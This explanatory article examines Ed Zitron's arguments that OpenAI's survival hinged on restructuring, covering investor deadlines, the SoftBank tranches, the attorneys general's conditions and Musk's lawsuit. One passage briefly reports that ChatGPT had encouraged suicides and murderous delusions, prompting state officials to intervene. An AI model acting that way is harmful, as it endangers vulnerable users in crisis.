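# Ed Zitron on OpenAI's for-profit conversion and the funding that depended on it

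## Why did OpenAI's funding depend on its legal structure?

Ed Zitron is a British technology writer who publishes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. His day job is running the public relations firm EZPR. In *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, a profile for the magazine *WIRED*, Craggs (2026) counted him among the loudest voices against AI and noted that he does publicity for AI companies. In 2024 and 2025 Zitron argued that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could not survive unless it changed its legal structure, that it might fail to do so in time, and that the change would not be enough to save it.

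OpenAI is an unusual company because a charity controls it. It has also lost a lot of money. Hu's *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia*, a Reuters report from October 2024, put revenue for that year at $3.6 billion and losses at more than $5 billion. OpenAI turned to investors to cover its cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income over a period. From October 2024, those investors' terms let them ask for money back or put less in if OpenAI did not restructure by a set date.

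### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products or revenue. A nonprofit cannot raise capital by selling ownership stakes, so the founders relied on donations. OpenAI (2024) reported $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk, as well as computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

By 2019, OpenAI's leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that does most economically valuable work better than people do. Donors were not going to give that much, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit and capped what investors could earn from it. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, the nonprofit's board oversaw the whole structure, and a limited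 liability company at the bottom held the assets, including the rights to OpenAI's models. Instead of ordinary shares in that company, investors and employees held rights to a portion of its profits, up to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that cap went to the nonprofit. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million, however large OpenAI grew.

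This capped-profit structure separated rights to the company's profits from control of it. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a program on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of the company's future profits. The nonprofit's board nonetheless had full authority over the business. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", a warning quoted in Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*. Microsoft still invested $1 billion in 2019.

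### What investors had against it

On its own, the cap looks like a remote worry. The $6.6 billion that investors put in during October 2024 would buy about 4.2 percent of OpenAI at a $157 billion valuation. For that stake to grow a hundredfold, the company would have to be worth about $15.7 trillion, though an investor with a lower cap would reach it sooner. As heise online pointed out in *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, the limits had played no practical role so far because there were no profits to limit.

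People invest in a company like OpenAI largely for the small chance of an enormous gain, which in this case would come from AGI. The cap on returns ruled out a gain of that size. It also left investors with a custom-made contract instead of the usual shares, and such a contract is harder to price and sell. OpenAI gave roughly this reason in December 2024, when it wrote that investors, at the scale of money it now wanted, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

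Control was the more immediate problem. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, who owe duties to its shareholders, OpenAI's directors owed theirs to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive to serve that mission. In November 2023, the board removed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, threatened to move most of the staff to Microsoft, and the board gave in and reinstated Altman.

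Investors still worried about the nonprofit board's power after Altman returned, even though the board had used that power once and lost, and his return had brought in directors with more conventional business backgrounds. Astral Codex Ten acknowledged these reasons for reassurance but argued that the new board still had a legal obligation to put humanity's good above shareholder value, and that this obligation made investors nervous even if it was perhaps only a "fig leaf". Fortune (2025) reported that investors had insisted to Altman that they did not want the nonprofit board to be able to jeopardize their money again. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors.

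### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan that would remove the cap and the board's power over the business. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a shareholder with its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, later described the proposal as a typical PBC beside an entirely separate nonprofit.

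Investors wanted OpenAI's business to become a company that can issue ordinary shares and pay unlimited returns, a change usually called conversion. In a court filing against Musk, who had sued to stop the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) rejected as false the claim that it planned to "convert" from a nonprofit into a for-profit, and said the change was to the existing for-profit entity beneath the nonprofit. That is a fair description of the legal entities, because the nonprofit would continue to exist. But it omits that the nonprofit would have given up its authority over the company and its claim on every dollar above the cap under the December plan.

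The law requires a buyer to pay full value for a charity's assets, and nobody knew what full value was in this case. Transformer reported that OpenAI meant to give the nonprofit a stake worth around $37.5 billion, and that valuation experts could not say whether the right figure was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the charity had to be compensated separately for giving up control, which may have been its most valuable asset.

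### The October 2024 round

Investors had set a date for the restructuring before OpenAI published its plan. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) that the valuation in the coming round depended on whether OpenAI could change its structure and remove the profit cap. The round closed on 2 October 2024 and raised $6.6 billion. Thrive Capital led it, and Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and several investment funds took part.

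The money came as convertible notes, which start out much like loans and turn into shares once a stated event happens. According to Hu, for these notes to convert, OpenAI had to become a for-profit that the nonprofit board no longer controlled and remove the cap on returns. It had two years, until October 2026, to do both.

Accounts differ on what would happen if the conversion failed. Hu's sources said investors could claw back their money or renegotiate the valuation. Axios, in *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), reported only that investors could ask for their money back. Understanding AI quoted the New York Times as saying that the investment would turn into debt. These accounts are compatible, because a note that never converts to shares remains a debt, so the term can be called the debt clause. The sources disagree on the interest rate. Transformer gave 9 percent,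 while Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, gave 10 percent in *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. If the rate is annual, interest would be $594 million or $660 million a year, a small difference relative to the $6.6 billion invested.

The difference between shares and debt was serious for OpenAI. Lenders can demand repayment, while shareholders can't and lose their money if the company fails. OpenAI was losing $5 billion a year, so it would have had to find the cash to repay lenders, most likely from new investors who had just watched it miss its deadline.

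A second Obsolete article, *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, draws two inferences from OpenAI's agreement to these terms. Such onerous terms imply that OpenAI had little choice, but the company must also have been confident of restructuring within two years, or it would not have offered the money back. Both can be true. The clause is good evidence that investors put a high value on the restructuring, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was desperate, because a confident borrower would also accept strict terms.

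### SoftBank's round

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed on 31 March 2025 to a much larger deal with a much shorter deadline. It published the deal's conditions in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), while press reports relied on unnamed sources for them. SoftBank would invest up to $40 billion, but planned for co-investors to provide $10 billion of that, leaving $30 billion of its own. The deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the investment, and adding the full $40 billion gives the $300 billion reported in headlines.

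The money was due in two instalments. The first, of $10 billion, was due in April 2025 and did not depend on restructuring. SoftBank supplied $7.5 billion of it and co-investors the rest. The second, of up to $30 billion, was due in December. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, reported that the planned split was $22.5 billion from SoftBank and $7.5 billion from other investors, and named Microsoft, Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive among the co-investors. To receive the full second instalment, OpenAI had to meet its condition by the end of 2025 or, "in certain circumstances", early 2026. Most press accounts left out the later date, and the end of 2025 became known as the deadline. It fell about nine months before the deadline in the October round.

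| Payment | Who pays | When | Condition | If OpenAI fails to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round, $6.6 billion | Thrive, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | October 2024 | End of nonprofit control and of the profit cap within two years | Investors can reclaim the money, reportedly with 9% interest, or renegotiate the price |
| SoftBank round, first tranche, $10 billion | SoftBank $7.5 billion, co-investors $2.5 billion | April 2025 | No restructuring required | Does not apply |
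| SoftBank round, second tranche, up to $30 billion | SoftBank $22.5 billion, co-investors $7.5 billion | December 2025 | Recapitalization by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances | SoftBank owes $10 billion; co-investors may add to it |

SoftBank's wording of its condition differed from the press version, and the difference mattered. *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (Singh, 2025), like most press reports, described the condition as a requirement to become a for-profit company. In its own notice, SoftBank asked for "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits and the amount each group of investors receives before the next group gets anything. Recapitalizing it meant replacing the capped profit rights with shares. That changed investors' financial rights, and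 the notice does not mention who appoints or dismisses the board. SoftBank may have had further conditions, since its annual report, in the chapter *Toward the ASI Era* (2025), refers to "certain closing conditions including the recapitalization". On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization that left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in formal control of the business, now OpenAI Group PBC.

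### Ten billion dollars or twenty?

Zitron wrote that OpenAI stood to lose $10 billion at the end of 2025. CNBC gave the same figure in *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* (2025), citing a source who said that SoftBank's part would shrink from $30 billion to $20 billion while the other investors' $10 billion stayed in place. Singh reported that SoftBank could cut the $40 billion round to $20 billion, a loss of $20 billion, and PYMNTS used the headline *Half of OpenAI's Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*.

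The higher figure, $30 billion, exceeds the lower one, $20 billion, because it includes money from co-investors. SoftBank had signed for up to $40 billion in its own name. If OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank's obligation for the second tranche dropped to $10 billion, so OpenAI could count on $20 billion, including the April payment. Co-investors might still contribute, and SoftBank specified that $10 billion from them would be in addition to its own $10 billion. Their money would bring the whole round to the $30 billion CNBC reported, down from $40 billion, but SoftBank did not guarantee that part.

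If OpenAI had missed the deadline, $20 billion of its funding would no longer have been guaranteed. The shortfall would have been roughly $10 billion if every co-investor had paid anyway. That is a generous assumption, because they too had bought rights that would turn into ordinary shares only after a restructuring. The $10 billion is also rounded, because co-investors had taken $2.5 billion of the April tranche, so SoftBank itself would have paid $17.5 billion after a missed deadline, not $20 billion. Zitron's $10 billion figure is defensible as a measure of how much SoftBank would have cut, but too low as a measure of how much OpenAI could have lost.

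If OpenAI had not converted, SoftBank would have withheld $20 billion of the $40 billion. Obsolete wrote that OpenAI would "have to return" the $20 billion, which confuses this deal with the October one. Only the holders of the $6.6 billion in notes from October could demand repayment. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, as it announced in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

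## Why did Zitron think OpenAI's survival depended on converting?

Zitron had written about OpenAI's structure since 2023, when he thought it no longer restrained anyone. He began to treat conversion as necessary for OpenAI's survival only after investors had attached deadlines to their funding.

### From side issue to main threat

Zitron's essay for Scientific American, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* (2023), appeared soon after the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. He argued that rich investors had overturned a decision that belonged to the board, which showed that the nonprofit was "entirely beholden" to capitalism. In his view, the new board answered to Altman, who answered to the financial interests that had restored him.

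Zitron's later argument can still hold, because OpenAI's contracts meant that even a charity without power could endanger the company. Even if the board was too weak to dismiss a chief executive, the legal structure around it still capped returns and kept investors from holding ordinary shares. From October 2024, OpenAI also faced a penalty for keeping that structure too long.

In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, from July 2024, Zitron listed five things OpenAI would have to do to last more than two years. It had to manage its dependence on Microsoft, raise more money than any startup in history and keep doing so, and make its models vastly cheaper to run. It also had to find new uses for them, and those uses had to be valuable enough to justify the spending. Conversion was not on the list. The technology news site The Information had estimated that OpenAI could lose $5 billion in 2024, so Zitron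 thought it needed at least that much new capital every year. He guessed that it would need $20 billion over two years. The largest single funding round he could find in the previous decade was the $14 billion that the Chinese payments company Ant Group raised in 2018.

Zitron mentioned the structure only in passing. He thought OpenAI would probably have to amend it to raise money on this scale, and he recalled Altman saying in 2023 that it ruled out a stock market listing. The second remark foreshadows his later argument. Startup investors usually hope to sell their shares to the public one day. Without a listing, they can sell only to another private buyer, which Zitron compared to a game of hot potato.

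By October 2024 the press had reported the debt clause. In *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, Zitron predicted that OpenAI would convert in "six or so months" and then "continue to lose money in exactly the same way". Later in the article he asked whether OpenAI could convert at all, and how it would pay the interest if it couldn't, but he did not reconcile this doubt with his prediction. Conversion was still secondary for him because he calculated that OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar it earned, and a new legal form would not change that ratio. At that rate, OpenAI would spend more than $27 billion to reach its 2025 revenue target of $11.6 billion.

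He also forecast that OpenAI would need another round at least as large by July 2025, probably $10 billion or more. He thought the valuation would have to be higher, since a lower one would upset existing investors and signal trouble. SoftBank signed its $40 billion deal in March 2025, at nearly twice the October valuation. Zitron was right that OpenAI would soon seek more money, but he greatly underestimated how much investors would offer.

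In an April 2025 monologue on his podcast, Zitron called OpenAI's nonprofit structure in many ways a more dire threat than its losses or its shortage of computing power. The structure mattered mainly because of the losses, since a profitable company could have stayed under its charity indefinitely. But the investors' terms had set a deadline for converting, which made the structure the more urgent problem. OpenAI could run losses for as long as investors covered them, but if it missed the deadline, its largest new backer could immediately pay less.

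### The argument of April 2025

The fullest version is *OpenAI Is A Systemic Risk To The Tech Industry*, which Zitron published in Where's Your Ed At the same month. Much of it concerns chip supply and the companies that would suffer if OpenAI failed. The part about conversion rests on five premises:

1. OpenAI expects revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025 and will spend about $28 billion to get it, so it will burn at least $14 billion.
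2. It has at most $20 billion to draw on before December. Half of that is SoftBank's first tranche, and the other half is the cash and bank credit that OpenAI reported in October 2024.
3. It has also promised about $19 billion to Stargate, the data center project that it announced with SoftBank in January 2025, and it cannot pay that without SoftBank's second tranche.
4. If OpenAI does not convert, the second tranche shrinks and the October 2024 investors can turn their $6.6 billion into debt.
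5. Nobody else is willing to provide money on this scale, and SoftBank itself has to borrow to do so.

Zitron therefore concluded that OpenAI had to convert or run out of money. Separately from this argument, he claimed that for legal reasons conversion "may be impossible" in time, and that it would not be enough, because OpenAI would need at least $40 billion a year even if SoftBank paid in full.

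He also touched on why investors disliked their profit rights, saying he did not know what the holders would receive in a bankruptcy. SoftBank's notice of the deal supports him on the value of converting. Once OpenAI met the condition, SoftBank's rights could become preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference", which means it would get its original investment back before ordinary shareholders received anything if the company was sold or wound up.

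### Checking the figures

Zitron extrapolated the $28 billion in the first premise from OpenAI's 2024 result. OpenAI spent about $9 billion that year and earned $4 billion, or $2.25 spent for every $1 earned, and he applied that ratio to the revenue forecast for 2025. The expected costs listed in his article add up to only about $18 billion: $13 billion for computing from Microsoft, up to $594 million for the computing company CoreWeave, at least $1 billion for Stargate and at least $3.5 billion for everything else. That would leave a gap of between $5 billion and $6 billion after revenue. Several of the items are minimums, so the true total could well have been higher, but the list does not support a burn of $14 billion.

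Zitron later obtained OpenAI's accounts and published them in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, after the Financial Times had verified them. Tolomia (2026) reported revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. The revenue forecast that Zitron had doubted was therefore slightly too low, and his own estimates of spending and losses were also too low.

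An operating loss is a poor guide to when a company will run out of money, though, because it includes costs that take no cash, such as paying staff in shares. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post critical of Zitron, quoted the Financial Times's figure of about $8 billion for the loss without such costs. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI's First Half Results*, reported a cash burn of $2.5 billion for the first six months of 2025. In November, Fortune (2025) described company documents that projected a loss of $9 billion for the year, or $1.69 spent for each dollar earned. Zitron's argument depended on how much cash OpenAI was using up, and his figure of $14 billion was well above that amount.

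Even by Zitron's own numbers, OpenAI would have got through 2025. If it had $20 billion and burned $14 billion, it would end the year with $6 billion. Elsewhere in the article, he estimated that it would have at most $16 billion available, which would leave $2 billion. The danger he described would come in 2026, when OpenAI would have little money left and bills for Stargate would fall due.

Zitron had good reason to worry about SoftBank. It planned to finance its first payment with loans from Mizuho Bank and others, and the ratings agency S&P Global expected the investment to weaken SoftBank's finances. Zitron calculated that SoftBank could borrow at most $57 billion, because it had promised to keep its debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings, which were worth about $229 billion. But the 25 percent limit applies to all of SoftBank's net debt, including what it already owed, so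 it had less room than that for new loans. SoftBank's policy also allows up to 35 percent in an emergency, or about $80 billion, so the limit was looser than he made it sound.

The claim that OpenAI needed $40 billion a year is weaker. Zitron inferred it from the size of the SoftBank round, which assumes that OpenAI would spend the whole sum in a year. OpenAI was due to receive only $10 billion of it before December. He also wrote that OpenAI was projected to burn $320 billion in five years, but the report he was quoting gave that figure for computing costs between 2025 and 2030, before counting any revenue. His claim that conversion would not end the losses is better supported. The documents described in Fortune projected that operating losses would grow to about three-quarters of revenue in 2028, three years after the restructuring.

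### What a missed deadline would have cost

The debt clause was the smaller of the two threats. Zitron had asked in October 2024 how OpenAI would pay the interest, but at 9 percent it would have been $594 million a year, only about 4 percent of the $14 billion he expected OpenAI to burn in 2025. Repaying the principal would have been harder. If investors had demanded all of it at once, which they could not have done before October 2026, OpenAI would have needed nearly half as much as he expected it to burn in 2025.

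SoftBank's deadline came sooner and put more money at risk, between $10 billion and $20 billion depending on the co-investors. How long that money would have lasted depends on the rate of spending:

| Assumed cash burn per year | Time covered by $10 billion | Time covered by $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion, the 2025 loss without non-cash items | 15 months | 30 months |
| $14 billion, Zitron's estimate for 2025 | about 9 months | about 17 months |
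| $40 billion, what Zitron thought OpenAI would need each year | 3 months | 6 months |

OpenAI's position at the end of 2025 is a more direct test. According to 赵 (Zhao), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese report based on the Financial Times's coverage, OpenAI then had just over $50 billion in assets, nearly half of it, or about $25 billion, in cash. SoftBank had paid in $22.5 billion only days before. If OpenAI had missed the deadline and spent the same amount, it would have started 2026 with about $15 billion if the co-investors had paid and about $5 billion if they had not. At the 2025 rate of spending, $15 billion would have lasted well over a year, while $5 billion would have lasted about seven months, or less if spending kept growing. The October noteholders could also have asked for their $6.6 billion before the year was out.

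The money at stake was large enough to put OpenAI in serious trouble. But the company would have failed only if its investors had also enforced their terms and everyone else had refused to lend or invest. Zitron did not show that either would happen. A condition like this protects the investor, who can waive it or extend the deadline.

SoftBank had good reason to be lenient. By the time of the second payment, it had already put $9.7 billion into OpenAI, including $2.2 billion from before the March 2025 deal. It also has to revalue its stake every quarter and report any fall as a loss, so pushing OpenAI into a crisis would have damaged its own accounts. SoftBank might still have used a missed deadline to demand a lower price, and OpenAI, if short of cash, could not have refused. A costly renegotiation therefore looks more likely than a collapse. It would have hurt existing shareholders and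 made it harder to raise the next round of the funding OpenAI relies on, but this is much less serious than the threat to OpenAI's survival that Zitron described.

### Did the structure keep investors away?

Zitron's argument also assumes that OpenAI could not have raised enough money under its existing structure. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's own *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter of 15 May to California's attorney general. In it, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of that structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing it soon.

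The lawyers had a motive for stressing this, since they were writing to an official who could block the restructuring, and their case was stronger if OpenAI needed the change rather than merely wanted it. They gave no names or amounts. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, published by Obsolete, pointed out that Bloomberg had earlier described the October 2024 round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than OpenAI wanted to take. Obsolete called this a direct contradiction, which goes too far, since some investors can refuse while others compete for a place. But if OpenAI was turning money away in October, the refusals had not yet hurt its fundraising much. Zitron reported that OpenAI was asking each investor for at least $250 million. When Apple dropped out of the talks, he guessed that it had looked at the accounts and disliked them, and did not mention the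 structure.

The main evidence against Zitron's view is how much OpenAI raised before converting. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023, while returns were capped and the nonprofit was in charge. The rounds of October 2024 and March 2025 each broke records under the same structure. These later rounds are weaker evidence, because OpenAI had promised to convert and investors might otherwise have offered far less. Microsoft's commitment is stronger evidence, but OpenAI needed much less money then. The evidence suggests that the structure made money harder and more expensive to raise, but it does not establish that keeping the structure could have left OpenAI with too little to survive.

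The lawyers blamed the refusals on the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", not on the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI had announced ten days earlier that it would keep. After that announcement, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view, according to Obsolete. SoftBank, at least, did not need OpenAI to abandon its whole structure, although Zitron had implied this was necessary when he wrote of turning a nonprofit into a for-profit.

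### Solvency and charity law

Zitron's argument was about whether OpenAI could pay its bills and whether the law would let it convert. He was not arguing that conversion would be good for anyone but OpenAI's investors, and his argument was not based on the fear that a profit-seeking company might build dangerous AI. In the same April newsletter, he dismissed *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about self-improving AI, as "fan fiction", and he did not think OpenAI was close to building AGI.

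Most opponents of the restructuring started from concerns other than OpenAI's finances. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) objected to moving control over AGI from a charity to a business, whatever the financial effect on OpenAI. Zitron also drew attention to a petition closer to his own concerns, sent on 9 April by a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups. *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) raised AI safety, but its main argument was about property. Under California law, a charity holds its assets in trust for its stated purpose. The petitioners accepted that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board had clear control of the new company. They argued that the failed dismissal of Altman had shown this control to be ineffective, much as Zitron had written in 2023, and that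 OpenAI now proposed to abolish it.

The petitioners wanted the attorney general to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits. They were following a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and California's regulators made them fund new foundations with the proceeds. The petitioners saw this as a way to rescue a charity, but by Zitron's reasoning, a halt that lasted past December would have cut off money OpenAI needed to survive.

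## Was Zitron right that the deadline might be impossible to meet?

Zitron expressed varying degrees of doubt about the deadline in an April 2025 issue of his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. In a heading, he wrote that converting by the end of 2025 "may be impossible". Below it, he wrote that he did not know how OpenAI could manage it even by October 2026, the later of its two deadlines. He gave an indication of the odds only later, when he discussed how OpenAI would pay for Stargate and called conversion "a difficult and unlikely proposition".

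OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline and nearly a year before the deadline set in October 2024. Zitron had earlier guessed that OpenAI would convert within "six or so months" of October 2024, which was too early by about half a year.

### The obstacles he listed

Zitron based his doubt on his own research and on conversations with unnamed experts. He thought OpenAI would have to "effectively dissolve itself" and set up an entirely new entity. It would then have to give its assets to other nonprofits, or sell or license them to the new company at fair market rates. Someone would first have to work out what those assets were worth. OpenAI would also have to satisfy state regulators, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and state tax agencies.

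The process could also be challenged in court. Musk's lawsuit was heading for trial, and Zitron expected further trouble from business rivals and California civil society groups. He acknowledged that he had simplified the subject.

### OpenAI changes its plan

The plan OpenAI was pursuing when Zitron wrote this did fail. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business. Altman told employees in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025) that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The subsidiary would still become a PBC with ordinary shares and no profit cap. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described Altman as "only partway" to his goal of separating the company from the nonprofit.

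Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, went further in *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. He said the attorneys general had rejected the December 2024 plan. Zitron had been right that regulators could stop what OpenAI was then proposing.

Zitron had not foreseen that investors would accept less than they had asked for. The October 2024 investors had asked for an end to nonprofit control, and Fortune (2025) wrote that SoftBank's deal had also originally required a fully for-profit corporation. Yet Altman said the $40 billion round was still on track. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), citing Altman, reported that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion.

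Altman had an obvious interest in saying that nothing had really changed, but SoftBank's finance chief agreed, and SoftBank's written condition did not mention control of the board. OpenAI could therefore give the attorneys general much of what they wanted on control without losing SoftBank's money. From then on, the deadline was much easier to meet than Zitron had thought in April.

### From many obstacles to one

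Zitron noticed the change, and in *Monologue*, a June 2025 podcast episode, he described OpenAI as trying to convert "part of itself" into a for-profit entity that the nonprofit board would still control. He now named OpenAI's deal with Microsoft as the "one big obstacle". Microsoft had obtained extensive rights to OpenAI's technology when it invested in 2019, and the two companies were arguing over their future relationship.

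In April, Zitron had not listed Microsoft among the obstacles to conversion. He was right to add it later, because Microsoft had the power to block the restructuring. TBPN Digest (2025) reported in September that a nonbinding agreement between the companies had ended a months-long stalemate, and that OpenAI would lose $19 billion in funding if it missed the year-end deadline. Microsoft gave its final consent on 28 October, in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

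By September Zitron had broadened his argument to OpenAI's total funding needs. In *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years*, he calculated that OpenAI needed at least $500 billion for its own operations and that its partners would have to raise another $432 billion or more. Even if OpenAI cleared every legal obstacle, it and its partners might fail to raise that much.

The deadline was still part of Zitron's case, however. According to a summary on daily.dev, his October newsletter *OpenAI Needs $400 Billion In The Next 12 Months* warned of a $20 billion "clawback" if OpenAI did not convert by October 2026. If the summary is accurate, he had treated two deals as one, much as Obsolete had, because only the $6.6 billion in notes had that deadline and could be reclaimed.

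### What the attorneys general required

California and Delaware both had a say because OpenAI is based in California and its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half and negotiated extensively with the company. He said he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

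The negotiations were tense. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". They added that their offices would enforce the company's duty to make AI safe. The day before the approval, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis.

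The attorneys general agreed not to object as long as OpenAI met a list of conditions. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* set out the main ones:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the committee and does not sit on the company's board.
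- The nonprofit has access to the company's models, staff and advanced research.
- Members of the nonprofit's board report to the attorneys general twice a year, and senior figures at the company do so every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before accepting any limit on its governance rights.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, a condition set by California.

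The attorneys general reserved the right to go to court in a dispute over these terms.

In exchange for the cap, the nonprofit received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not say how many shares, but a person involved in the talks told The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion.

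SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion at about the same time and paid it on 26 December, so OpenAI lost none of the money SoftBank could have withheld.

### Which obstacles were real?

Zitron's main error about the deadline was to misdescribe what OpenAI had to do. OpenAI had never planned to dissolve the nonprofit, and its December 2024 plan, published more than three months before his article, kept the nonprofit as a shareholder. The business was already in a for-profit subsidiary, so OpenAI needed to change what investors owned there, which is far simpler than winding up a charity and distributing its property.

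His argument about valuation was stronger. Experts had disagreed about the nonprofit's fair compensation by a factor of a hundred, and Musk had complicated matters by bidding $97.4 billion for its assets, an episode discussed in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose*. OpenAI avoided much of this difficulty by paying in shares. A cash sale would have required a single price for assets whose value was changing quickly. With shares, the two sides could agree on a percentage, and the value of the payment would rise or fall with the company's.

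The $37.5 billion stake reported under the earlier plan was about 24 percent of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation, so the nonprofit's share rose by only about two percentage points in the final deal. Almost all of the stake's increase to $130 billion came from OpenAI's higher valuation.

The deal also did not settle whether the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was fair. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, even if its new control rights were as strong as the old ones. He assumed that it had been entitled to most of OpenAI's future profits. Chan Loui, the nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, had inferred that its share was probably no more than half. At OpenAI's valuation of roughly $500 billion, that would make the nonprofit's claim worth up to about $250 billion and its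 loss up to about $120 billion. Either loss would be very large for a charity, but it did not delay the deal because the attorneys general accepted the terms.

State regulators were the most serious obstacle on Zitron's list. They forced OpenAI to abandon its first plan and then negotiated over the second until about nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline. But they also had reasons to settle, since both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI had become one of the most important companies in California. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave the state if sued, although the Wall Street Journal had reported that executives were privately discussing a move. Obsolete concluded that the decision was more political than legal, since the legal experts it consulted thought OpenAI should have to prove that the change would advance its charitable mission.

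Civil society groups could not block the restructuring themselves, but they helped change it. Altman cited civic leaders when he announced the May reversal. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organize the Not For Private Gain letters that urged the attorneys general to intervene.

The tax authorities mattered much less than Zitron expected. OpenAI visibly needed consent only from the two attorneys general and Microsoft. One likely reason is that the nonprofit survived and received shares in return for its old rights, so OpenAI avoided the liquidation that Zitron thought the IRS would have to examine.

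### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit was a real threat to the restructuring. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had made clear that she could block it if Musk had the legal standing to ask for that. But the trial took place in spring 2026, months after SoftBank had made its final payment, so only an order issued before trial could have made OpenAI miss the deadline.

Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, and sought $134 billion. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a nine-person jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours after a three-week trial and found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 18 May and dismissed his claims.

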